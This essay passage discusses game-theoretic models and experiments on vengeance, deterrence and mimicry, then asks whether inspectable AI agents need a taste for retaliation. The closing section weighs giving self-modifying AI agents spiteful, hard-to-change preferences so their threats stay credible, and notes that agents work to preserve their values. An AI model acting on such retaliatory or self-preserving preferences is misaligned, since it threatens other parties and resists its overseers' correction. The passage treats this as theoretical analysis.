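Friedman and Singh then let selection choose v itself as well as the share of avengers. They assumed that a very vengeful person is easier to tell from an unvengeful one than a mildly vengeful person is. In their formula, the chance that Other gets Self's type wrong is

0.5 × exp(−k × v²)

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how precise perception is. At v = 0, the signal is no better than a coin toss. As v grows, the mistakes become rarer, and they do so faster when k is high. A rise in v makes Other more likely to recognise the threat, but it also makes Self spend more whenever it punishes. In equilibrium, a small change in v gains as much from recognition as it loses in punishment, and the avengers earn exactly as much as the unvengeful.

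They found that this game has only two long-run equilibria. In one there are no vengeful types, and the players gain nothing from each other except by accident. This equilibrium exists whatever the precision, error rate or cost of punishing. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful types live side by side, everyone tries to trust, and Other usually cooperates. Solving Friedman and Singh's equations for the second equilibrium, with c at 0.5 and e at 0.05, gives these values:

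| Precision k | Chance of misreading a Self with v = 2 | Equilibrium v | Chance of misreading in equilibrium | Share of avengers | Self's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 4.50 | 7% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 2.07 | 14% | 66% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1.40 | 19% | 71% | 0.75 |

The level of vengeance falls as people get better at reading each other's dispositions. When they read each other badly, only a ferocious temper is noticeable, so only ferocious avengers remain. With better perception, a milder temper is enough to be noticed, and avengers lose less by punishing accidents. Misreading still becomes more common in equilibrium, because milder avengers are harder to tell from everyone else.

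The finding covers only limited precision, up to a k of about 0.61. Above that, the value of v at which the two effects balance no longer earns the most, and the proof of the second equilibrium no longer holds. The table therefore cannot be extrapolated to show that vengeance disappears as perception becomes perfect. A separate calculation for exact perception shows that the best v is just above c.

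If Self loses 2 for each unit of harm it inflicts, the second equilibrium exists only for k below about 0.3, because sharper perception would bring v under the threshold. Mistakes in action must also be fairly rare, below about 23% when k is 0.5 and 13% when it is 0.1. If the chance of misreading shrinks too slowly as v rises, there may be no equilibrium with avengers. Friedman and Singh left open whether a population that strays from the second equilibrium returns to it. They conjectured that the equilibrium without avengers attracts any population that starts close enough to it, and that the second may do so only under some assumptions about how people adapt.

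A population without avengers therefore needs some way to cross the low point in payoffs. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) suggests that repeated dealings between the same people provide a way across. Suppose Other applies a discount factor to a continuing cooperative relationship, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the chance of future dealings with how much Other values them. Other cooperates with an unvengeful partner if the factor is above 1/2. If c is 0.5, this threshold falls to 1/3 when the partner's v is 0.25 and to 1/6 when it is 0.4. So vengefulness too mild to deter a stranger can be useful among familiar people, and it can grow there until it deters strangers too.

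### Mimics

In these models, Other may make mistakes about Self, but nobody deliberately misleads Other. The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that a theory relying on visible preferences should also explain why they stay visible. In their paper on small groups, Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly. The Monarch butterfly feeds on toxic milkweed, which makes it unpalatable, and birds learn to avoid its bright markings. Birds also avoid the Viceroy because its markings are almost identical, and Friedman and Singh say it gets this protection without the Monarch's unpleasant diet.

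The trust game creates the same incentive for mimicry. In the earlier example, an avenger whom Other always recognised would average 0.760. An unvengeful Self would average 0.855 if Other always took it for an avenger, because it would get the same cooperation without punishing accidental defections, but −0.045 if Other recognised it as unvengeful. An unvengeful Self could therefore gain a lot by passing as an avenger, and an avenger could gain a little by secretly becoming less vengeful.

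As mimics spread, a threatening appearance becomes a less reliable sign of vengefulness. With harm at 4, Other still cooperates with everyone who looks vengeful as long as at least a quarter of them really are. But mimics earn more than avengers while Other cooperates, so the avengers' share keeps falling. When it drops below a quarter, Other starts to defect, and looking vengeful no longer protects either type. The avengers still don't recover, because each defection takes 3 from an avenger and only 1 from a mimic. Monarch butterflies may do better against their Viceroy mimics because birds can taste the difference. Friedman and Singh note that Monarchs can persist among many Viceroys if they survive being spat out.

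Friedman and Singh's solution again relies on groups. Within a small group, people interact and gossip enough to learn who would really retaliate. Outsiders cannot learn this about each member, but may know the group's reputation. Each member would then like the group to be feared without having to take revenge on outsiders themselves. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups deal with this through status. A member who is less vengeful than the group expects loses standing, and with it access to resources such as land, fishing holes or marriage partners. In their model, the expected level of vengeance, v, is higher than the level people actually have. For example, a group might hold that the right v is 3 while its members settle at 2.

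This still leaves outsiders who pretend to belong. Friedman and Singh propose three ways to deal with them:

- Members can use signals that are harder for impostors to copy, such as tattoos too painful for anyone who isn't tough.
- They can keep changing their signals as impostors catch up, or keep away from them.
- They can punish impostors directly. Higher castes in Indian villages, for example, enforced codes of dress that lower castes were not allowed to copy.

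Each of these takes effort, and punishing impostors raises the old problem of who will bother to do it. Friedman and Singh think frequent dealings within the group can solve it, but they admitted in their later paper that it remains open for large populations without such groups.

### How much deception has to cost

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Each person has some level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce material payoff because brains use energy and time spent learning to deceive can't be spent on other skills. When two people meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither deceives the other, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

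The secret handshake still works in this setting, so in almost every game only efficient outcomes can be stable. But an efficient outcome must also survive deceivers. In games where players can hold an opponent below the efficient payoff, Heller and Mohlin proved that the outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. That cost is the minimum, over all levels of sophistication, of what a deceiver gives up to reach a level divided by its chance of fooling an unsophisticated opponent at that level.

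In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting on a cooperator brings 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Suppose only one level of deception is worth considering, and it reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.4. If deceivers succeed half the time, they gain 0.5 on average, which is more than the 0.4 they lose, so cooperation cannot last. If they succeed a quarter of the time, they gain only 0.25 on average, and cooperation can be stable. Everyone in a stable population has the lowest level of sophistication, because nobody deceives and everyone acts alike, so greater sophistication would only reduce a person's payoff.

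Punishment keeps this population stable. Its members use their harshest option against anyone they can see would not always cooperate, so an undisguised cheat does worse than they do. Only successful deceivers escape this punishment. If deception takes too little effort, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that there may then be an endless cycle, in which naive cooperators give way to a mixture of more and less sophisticated people who treat each other badly, and that mixture gives way to naive cooperators again.

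Even a very large payoff penalty for deception does not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if people sometimes fail to see honest opponents' preferences. Heller and Mohlin confirmed this for any observability below 1. An outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium can be stable at any level of observability, because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

Cooperation backed by a threat in the trust game is closer to the second case. Other gains nothing by defecting on a real avenger, and without accidents, an avenger would gain nothing by secretly ceasing to be vengeful. With accidents, it would gain about 0.1, because a mimic earns 0.855 and an avenger earns 0.760. By the logic of Heller and Mohlin's condition, mimics would not outcompete avengers if the disguise reduced their payoff by more than this. The same disguise could still be worth as much as 0.9 to an unvengeful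 Self that Other would otherwise recognise. The gain from mimicry grows with the avenger's vengefulness. It would be about 0.24 at v = 5 but only 0.02 just above the threshold, so a mild avenger is much less vulnerable to imitators, as long as Other can still tell that it is dangerous.

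## What people's retaliation gains them and costs them

The models of mimicry assume that Other can tell, at least roughly, who would retaliate. In laboratory experiments, mostly with small sums of money, economists and psychologists have tested whether people can do this and whether those who retaliate end up better off. Anthropologists have studied the second question among people who killed for revenge.

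### Angry faces

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether looking angry makes a threat more believable. They ran a $1 ultimatum game online with 870 participants. Before making an offer, each proposer read a demand for either 50% or 70% of the money and watched a short clip of a face, both supposedly from the responder. Every clip showed the same actress, looking either neutral or angry.

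Proposers offered more to a responder who looked angry when she demanded 70%, but her expression made no difference when she demanded half. The commitment theory predicts this result. Responders often turn down less than half, so a threat to do so is believable whatever the responder's expression. A threat to refuse an even split and leave with nothing is much harder to believe, and anger gave proposers some reason to believe it. Reed and DeScioli argue that if the angry face had swayed people in some other way, it should have raised offers in both cases.

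But the actress was only posing as angry and had no decision to make. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, Reed admits being surprised that a posed expression worked at all. Proposers also offered more when the researchers told them the clip showed only a "typical responder" and not their own partner. So people respond to anger in the way the theory requires, but someone faking anger would have earned as much as someone who would really retaliate.

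### Threats in words

The $20 game comes from an experiment that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. One player shares or grabs, and the other can accept that choice or destroy everything. Each person played 20 rounds with changing partners. Grabbing always gave the first player $10 more than sharing, and punishing cost the second player varying amounts from $1 to $5.

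The table gives the results of the two-stage game in the half of the sessions where players could not send messages. Its last column is the proportion of grabs that second players would have to punish before a first player who cared only about money would do better, on average, by sharing.

| Punishing costs | Grabber loses | First players who shared | Grabs punished | Needed to make grabbing unprofitable |
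|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 68% | 65% | 53% |
| $2 | $18 | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| $3 | $17 | 35% | 38% | 59% |
| $4 | $16 | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| $5 | $15 | 8% | 8% | 67% |

Selfish second players would never punish, but many of these second players did. Like Friedman and Singh's avenger, they punished less when it cost more, and hardly anyone punished at $5. They punished often enough to make grabbing worse than sharing on average only when punishment cost them $1. First players seem to have understood most of this, since they mostly shared when punishment was cheap and mostly grabbed when it was not.

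In the other sessions, the second player could send a short message, and the overall rate of sharing rose from 41% to 58%. A little over half of the messages were threats to punish. Second players made 709 threats across the two-stage game and a longer version. First players gave way to 433 of them and defied 276, and second players carried out 119 of the defied threats, or 43%. In the two-stage game, second players who sent some other kind of message punished only 18% of grabs.

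More than half of the defied threats were therefore bluffs, and bluffing contributed to the deterrence. After the messages in the two-stage game, first players estimated the chance of punishment at 60% on average, while second players estimated a 45% chance that they would punish. The messages raised second players' earnings and lowered first players' earnings, for a combined gain of about $1 a game.

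Dufwenberg and colleagues take the results as support for their theory that making a threat raises people's expectations and so makes them angrier when they are defied. Second players who had expected a share were more likely to punish a grab, and those who had sent mostly threats reported slightly more anger at one. However, participants chose whether to threaten, and those who said they were willing to punish unfair offers sent more threats, so some threats may only have reflected a temper the sender already had.

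Other experiments on threats have had mixed results. *Threats*, an earlier draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), describes one by Croson and colleagues in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones. Masclet and colleagues found that threats raised contributions to a common pool, but less so with repetition. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, threateners had five chances to carry out their threats and did so once, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

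Bayer (2019) tested credibility more directly by comparing prisoner's dilemmas in which players could punish each other afterwards. Punishing was part of an equilibrium in only one version, so a selfish player could have had a reason to go through with it only there. The chance to punish raised cooperation no more in that version than in the other. People evidently expected others to punish even when it was against the punisher's own interests, and they would have been wrong to predict each other's behavior by selfish backward induction.

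People may also be reluctant to use a commitment fully. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let responders bind themselves in advance to reject proposals. These responders had the same incentives as a proposer in the ultimatum game and could have demanded nearly everything. They took advantage of this, but demanded less than theory predicts and less than ultimatum proposers claim for themselves.

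### Recognising who will reject an offer

A hot temper benefits its owner only if other people can distinguish it from an act. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested this by photographing and filming 131 people at Tilburg before telling them anything about the game they would play. These people then made real decisions as responders in an ultimatum game over €9, in which the proposer could offer them either €5 or €2. All 62 who were offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 offered €2, 20 rejected it, which left both players with nothing.

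In Amsterdam, 304 observers then looked at pairs of responders, one who had accepted €2 and one who had rejected it, and earned money for identifying the rejecter. Those who saw photographs were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw videos were right 51.7% of the time, which could easily be luck. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports the result for photographs and describes it as an improvement of about 10% over guessing.

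Observers did no better than chance (50.5%) when the responders had stated in advance the smallest offer they would accept. A person's face may therefore show something about how they react to an insult but nothing about a policy they settled on calmly.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found that observers were right more often, about 62% of the time with photographs, when the rejecter was among the quarter of responders who got angriest. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the software read the faces of only 25 responders at the moment they saw the low offer, and among those the rejecters were not reliably angrier than the accepters. For everyone else, the researchers estimated anger from facial asymmetry, the one facial trait that had predicted it. The "angry" rejecters were therefore largely people with lopsided faces, and someone who always picked the more lopsided face would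 have been right 69% of the time. If the link is real, it may help with the problem of mimics, because people can't easily fake the shape of their face.

A calculation with their figures shows how little a proposer could gain from judging by a face who will reject a low offer. About 29% of responders rejected €2, so offering €2 earned the proposer almost €5 on average, compared with €4 for the generous offer. The low offer remains the better choice until the chance of rejection passes 43%. If a proposer who sees a single face can judge it correctly 54.8% of the time, a person who looks like a rejecter will be one about 33% of the time, and the proposer should still offer €2. At 62% accuracy, the chance of rejection is still only 40%. At 69% it reaches 48%, and the proposer would do better to make the generous offer to someone who looks like a rejecter.

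Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that modest accuracy in reading faces can matter, since in the model of Dekel and colleagues even rarely visible preferences can change which ones survive. But Pardo showed that this result depends on clear signals, and faces give vague ones. Observers misread photographs 45% of the time, whereas in Friedman and Singh's equilibrium with avengers, Other misreads Self between 7% and 19% of the time in the cases worked out earlier. People who know each other have much more evidence, including voices, gossip and past quarrels, so a vengeful disposition probably gains more from acquaintances and their friends than from strangers.

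### What punishers earn

The losses from taking revenge are easy to record, but a wrong that someone decided not to commit usually leaves no trace. Counting only the punishments that followed threats in the $20 game would show 119 occasions on which someone gave up between $1 and $5 for nothing. It would leave out the 433 cases in which a first player gave way and the threatener got $10 more without punishing anyone.

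The best-known experiments on costly punishment were run by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool that benefits everybody. Each member earns the most by contributing nothing, and contributions usually collapse. When members could pay to reduce the earnings of particular others, people who stayed in the same group contributed 95% of their money, while people who joined a new group every round contributed between 60% and 70%, even though they would not interact again with the people they punished (Fehr and Henrich 2003, *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*).

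Fehr and Gächter also ran an experiment that comes closer to the trust game. Player A chose how far to cooperate, and then B did the same. A could then spend money to reward or punish B, and each dollar spent raised or lowered B's earnings by $2.50. The game ended there, so a selfish A would have spent nothing. Many A players punished low cooperation, and B players expected this. B players cooperated much more than they did when A had no such option.

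These results show that a population with enough punishers can deter cheating, but not that individuals gain by being punishers. In the group experiments, everyone benefits from the contributions that punishment brings in, including members who contribute but never punish. Those members save what punishers spend on punishing, like an unvengeful Self who benefits from other people's reputation for revenge.

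Punishment also costs both the punisher and the punished money, and a group needs time to earn it back. According to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. Earnings in the groups with punishment then rose steadily, while earnings in the other groups stayed flat or fell.

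In most of these experiments, the people punished could not retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which they could. About a quarter of all punishments provoked retaliation. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish, where most members free-rode. The earlier *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004) reports the same decline among people who stayed in the same group and among strangers.

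Friedman and Singh's trust game leaves out the possibility that Other strikes back when punished, and adding it makes deterrence harder. Suppose that a punished Other returns the same amount of harm a quarter of the time, and that Self expects this. Self then expects to lose 0.75 instead of 0.5 for each unit of harm it inflicts. If its taste for revenge, v, is 0.75, it now inflicts harm of 1 instead of 1.5. That only cancels Other's gain from defecting, so the threat no longer reliably deters. Self would need a stronger taste for revenge to deter Other as well as before, and would lose more each time it retaliated.

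When people can retaliate, punishment does not necessarily raise earnings, even over many rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let groups interact for 30 rounds. Punishment raised earnings if nobody could avenge it, but when members could punish anyone, including those who had punished them, earnings did not improve over time compared with groups that could not punish at all. Bayer found that counter-punishment was equally common whether or not the original punishment was in the punisher's interest, and took this as a sign that counter-punishment was more emotional than strategic.

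In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber and colleagues (2008) had 104 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. In some treatments, players could also pay 1 to take 4 from the other player. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The highest earners punished the least. They usually responded to a defection by withholding cooperation in the next round, without paying to punish.

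The link between punishing and earning less does not prove that punishing made people poorer, because someone who keeps meeting defectors will earn less and also have more occasions to punish. According to *When Punishment Pays*, the experiment's design also makes punishment look bad, because players could not punish and cooperate in the same round, and two people can already discipline each other by withholding cooperation. Punishment aimed at one person is more useful in a larger group, where refusing to contribute also hurts those who cooperated.

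Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, added punishment to a prisoner's dilemma in which some players were stronger than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no further benefit and sometimes led them to defect again and retaliate. This supports Dreber and colleagues on how to respond to a partner who has already defected. But neither experiment let players build a reputation for vengeance before play began, and according to the commitment argument, the benefit comes from that reputation.

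People sometimes punish cooperators as well as cheats. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, people punished almost nobody except those who contributed less than they did. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they also heavily punished people who contributed as much or more. This was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse things like tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues suggest revenge as one explanation. Participants could not see who had punished them, so someone punished for contributing little might punish the high contributors as the most likely suspects.

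If the suspicion is right, this is retaliation, and it deters people from enforcing the rule. If not, it punishes people for being generous. The trust game excludes both cases by assuming that only a defection triggers Self's anger and that Self knows who defected.

### Blood revenge and children

Hirshleifer's and Frank's evolutionary argument is about fitness, which laboratory earnings measure poorly. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon tried to measure fitness among the Yanomamö of the Amazon forest. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), he estimated that 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in killing someone. About 30% of deaths among adult men were violent. Men who had killed had, on average, about two and a half times as many wives and three times as many children as other men.

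Part of the gap is due to age, because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. Among men over 40, killers had about seven children each and the others just over four, a large difference but well short of threefold. According to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson contested the link between killing and having more children because of age, and also because headmen are often killers and have several wives for other reasons. Comparing living men also leaves out the killers who were themselves killed and so had no more children.

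In *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015), Ferguson went beyond the statistics and disputed both that competition for women drove the fighting and that the Yanomamö lived untouched by the outside world. If he is right, the wars Chagnon observed are doubtful evidence about the conditions in which human anger evolved.

Beckerman and colleagues (2009), in *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, found the opposite of Chagnon's result in a society that may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. They interviewed 121 elders, reconstructed the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors, and found that the more aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success than the milder ones. *Singing to the Plants* (2009) notes that they designed the study to avoid the methodological objections to Chagnon's. Beckerman and colleagues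 suggest that the spacing of revenge raids may explain the difference between the two peoples. A man who has avenged a relative can use his reputation to marry and raise children if a long peace follows, but not if the next raid comes too soon.

Neither study isolates the effect of a vengeful disposition. A man may join a raid because he is furious, because his kin expect it or because he wants a wife, and the records don't distinguish these motives. The studies also compare men who live alongside one another. Chagnon reported that, in the Yanomamö's own view, a group known for swift retaliation suffers fewer attacks. If so, a mild man in a fierce village is protected without having to risk his life in raids. Comparing him with a fiercer neighbour measures the neighbour's risk from raiding but leaves out most of the benefit to the village. It would be more useful to compare groups that differ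 in reputation but are otherwise alike, though such groups would be hard to find.

Still, vengeance can't have been a very reliable deterrent among the Yanomamö, because nearly half of the grown men had taken part in a killing. If threats of revenge had usually prevented killings, few men would have had to carry them out.

### Whether people punish in order to deter

Suppose a thief gains 100 from a theft. If the police always catch him, a penalty just over 100 is enough to deter him, but if they catch him one time in ten, the penalty has to be over 1,000. Someone who punishes to deter should therefore be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect, while someone who wants the thief to get what he deserves should care about how bad the theft was and not about the chance of catching him.

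Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, used differences of this kind to find out which aim people have when they punish. They asked participants to sentence offenders in short descriptions of crimes. In the first of three studies, with 336 people, sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but hardly changed with how easy the crime was to detect or how common it was. In another, participants said they strongly favoured deterrence as a reason for punishing, but then sentenced offenders according to what they deserved. *Revenge*, a review of psychological research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), likewise describes people who try to match the penalty to the wrong.

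Participants in economic games also punish when they cannot deter anyone. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak in which some participants received feedback only after the last round, too late to change anybody's behaviour. People punished about as much as when feedback came earlier. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) used a game in which rejecting an unfair offer was not retaliation, because the responder lost his own share while the proposer kept hers. Between 30% and 40% of responders still rejected the offer, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was about the same when the proposer would never find out.

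Defenders of the theory that anger exists to deter usually reply to these apparently contrary findings that people can have a motive without knowing the function it evolved to serve. Reed and DeScioli give the example of disgust, which protected people from infection long before anyone knew about microorganisms. In the same way, natural selection could have favoured a desire to see wrongdoers suffer because the desire deterred others, even though the person who feels it thinks only of the wrong. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* applies this distinction to revenge, treating the pleasure of striking back as the immediate motive and deterrence as the evolved function.

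The commitment argument requires the motive for revenge to differ from its function, since someone who punishes only for the benefits is no threat in a single meeting. The Waorani may illustrate how little avengers need to understand about that function. Boster, Yost and Peeke note in *Rage, Revenge, and Religion* that Waorani men, whose language has no term for revenge killing, responded to the death of relatives by attacking their enemies.

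The findings are therefore compatible with the commitment theory, but another theory could also explain them. People might have acquired the same motive because punishing usually benefited the punisher in small groups whose members met repeatedly, and still feel it among strangers, where it brings no such benefit. Fehr and Henrich reject this explanation, partly because participants clearly distinguish one-off from repeated encounters and contribute much more when they will meet again. This is good evidence that people know when they won't meet again, but weaker evidence that their anger adjusts to that knowledge. Emotions can persist despite what people know. Reed and DeScioli mention, for example, that people feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know that somebody has sterilised it.

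A motive that responds to the offense rather than to the deterrent effect will sometimes produce too much or too little punishment. Suppose the thief's victim is always angry enough to inflict harm of 300. If the victim always catches the thief, this is three times the 100 that deterrence requires. If the victim catches him one time in ten, the expected harm is only 30, so the thief steals anyway and is occasionally punished. The victim's anger does not adjust for this, because the chance of detection does not affect how angry people get.

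Retaliation can also create a new grievance, because someone who sees their original offence as minor or accidental may regard the penalty as a new wrong and want to retaliate in turn. The counter-punishment that Nikiforakis recorded is what one would expect if two people each want the other to suffer in proportion to the harm but disagree about how much harm there was.

Selection may do little to reduce excessive vengefulness if people rarely have to act on it. In the trust game with accidental defections 5% of the time, an avenger with v at 5 earned about 0.21 less per meeting than one with v at 0.75. At 1%, the difference shrinks to about 0.04. As deterrence improves, an excessive temper lowers its owner's payoff less, but it can do more harm on the rare occasions when deterrence fails.

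## Whether inspectable AI systems need a taste for retaliation

Strangers learn little about a person's temper from a photograph, so people who want others to fear their revenge depend mostly on reputation. Programs are easier to examine because anyone with a copy can read the instructions. If AI systems could check each other's code, preferences or policy before dealing with each other, they wouldn't have to rely on each other's claims. With this verifiable transparency, a target could believe a threat because it had found the instruction to carry it out, whether or not the threatener wanted revenge.

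### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starting from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gives a program to a computer, which lets each program read the other and then plays the moves they choose. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

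With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator), the programs match and both players get 3. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of the game in which players choose programs.

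Schelling's threatener would rather not follow through when the time comes. Tennenholtz's players choose their programs beforehand, and the programs then run as written, so nobody has to want the punishment. That hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting benefits the punisher anyway, but his general theorem also covers punishments that hurt the punisher. He defines each player's threat point as the most that player can get when all the others act to minimize its payoff. Any outcome that gives everybody at least their threat point can be a program equilibrium, because the programs can hold anyone who deviates to that level. Bob, for example, could submit a program that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money whenever her program presses the button that ruins him, even though doing so costs him $1,000.

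The theorem supports exploitative arrangements as well as cooperative ones. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat point is 1, so two programs could settle on an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 3.5. The exploited player accepts this because switching to any other program would give them at most 1.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because a stray space makes two otherwise identical programs different, and they then defect on each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behavior rather than its exact text. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. With ε at 0.05, a program that always defects gets 1.15 on average against it, and one that always cooperates gets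 3. When two copies meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. The last copy in the chain cooperates, and each copy before it then does the same.

This resembles tit-for-tat, with a simulated move in place of the previous round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites Oesterheld's proof that games between programs of this general kind correspond to repeated games, so strangers who meet once could get some of the benefits of a long relationship. The method is harder to use with three players, because each simulation may have to run two others. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the expected number grows exponentially.

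Other programs look for proofs. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof below a certain length that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that his simulating program and a proof-searching one form a cooperative equilibrium.

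### Four agents under inspection

Suppose that in the trust game Other can read Self completely before choosing, c is still 0.5, and Other defects by accident 5% of the time. Self could be selfish, a bluffer that is equally selfish but threatens harm of 1.5 for any defection, an avenger with v = 2, or a program that has no feelings about Other and inflicts harm of 1.01 after every defection.

| Self | Harm after a defection | What happens | Self's average payoff | Other's average payoff |
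|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | Self opts out | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffer | 0 | Self opts out | 0 | 0 |
| Avenger, v = 2 | 4 | Self trusts, Other means to cooperate | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Program with a fixed penalty | 1.01 | Self trusts, Other means to cooperate | 0.875 | 1.00 |

The bluffer would have averaged 0.90 if Other had believed its threat, but Other can inspect it, so it earns no more than the selfish Self. The avenger and the fixed-penalty program deter equally well, but accidents reduce the avenger's payoff by 0.10 per encounter and the program's by only 0.025. Other also does better with the program, so it would avoid the avenger if it could choose its partners.

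This comparison makes vengeance look a little worse than it is, because an avenger with v just above 0.5 would inflict the same harm as the program and lose the same 0.025. Inspection removes the need for a vengeful disposition strong enough for others to notice. Friedman and Singh found that the equilibrium level of vengeance falls as perception becomes more accurate, at least within the range their proof covers. A designer with a fully readable agent can simply choose the smallest penalty that works.

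If Self can also read Other, it may not need a penalty. It could trust Other only if Other's program would cooperate, and opt out otherwise. Other then gets 1 by submitting a cooperative program and 0 by submitting a treacherous one. A selfish Self would also want to opt out when facing a known defector, so its threat to do so is credible without commitment. Self averages 0.90, because it still loses 1 when Other slips but never loses anything by punishing. Parfit's transparent people, who keep their promises, reach the same result.

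This works because Self can refuse to deal with Other. Bob has no such choice when Alice can ruin him whatever he does, and a country cannot avoid having neighbours. Retaliation, and whether it requires a taste for it, matters mainly in cases like these, where the victim controls only what happens after the harm is done.

### What a taste might add

The table assumes that reading an agent's code tells Other what the agent will do. This is true of the short programs in Tennenholtz's paper, but a large language model is a file of billions of numbers, and having the file is far from enough to predict how the model will respond to a betrayal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) describe precise reading of source code as a standard assumption of this literature that later work should relax.

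Self needs a larger penalty when Other doubts that Self will punish. If Other thinks the chance of punishment is only 60%, a penalty of 1.01 amounts to an expected harm of about 0.6 and no longer deters, so Self needs a penalty of at least 1.67. A penalty of 4 deters as long as Other thinks the chance is above one in four. An avenger with v = 2 therefore has a large safety margin, but so would a program with a penalty of 4. A taste helps here only if it is easier to detect than a rule. That is conceivable, since a strong taste should show up in more situations than a rule about one kind of breach.

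Rules also fail when circumstances change. The next table keeps v at 2 and the fixed penalty at 1.01, and varies what Other gains by defecting and what Self gives up per unit of harm.

| Other's gain from defecting | Self's cost per unit of harm | Avenger's harm | Does the avenger deter? | Does the fixed penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | Yes | No |
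| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0.05 | 40 | Yes | Yes |

The avenger still deters defection under the larger temptation in the second row because it was already punishing excessively. It fails when punishing requires a larger sacrifice from Self, and when punishing requires little sacrifice it inflicts 40 times the necessary harm. Inflicting slightly more harm than Other gained would be a better rule, because it deters in all four rows. But Self must be able to measure the gain, and someone must have foreseen what would count as a defection, whereas an avenger needs no list of offences. A language model could follow a broad instruction, such as to answer bad faith in proportion. This would cover more cases without any taste for harm, though Other would find it harder to check than a number.

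The most serious argument for a taste for retaliation concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. After a defection, the program in the four-agent table would lose 0.5 by punishing and gain nothing. If it can edit its own code and cares only about its payoff, it deletes the penalty, and Other, knowing this, defects. An avenger would keep the penalty because it wants to punish. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be harder to change than other parts of an agent's policy, since agents will generally work to preserve what they value. They raise this as a reason to keep spite out of AI systems, but the same persistence would make a vengeful AI's threats dependable. This reasoning is close to MacIntosh's argument that a threatener has to change its desires as well as its intentions.

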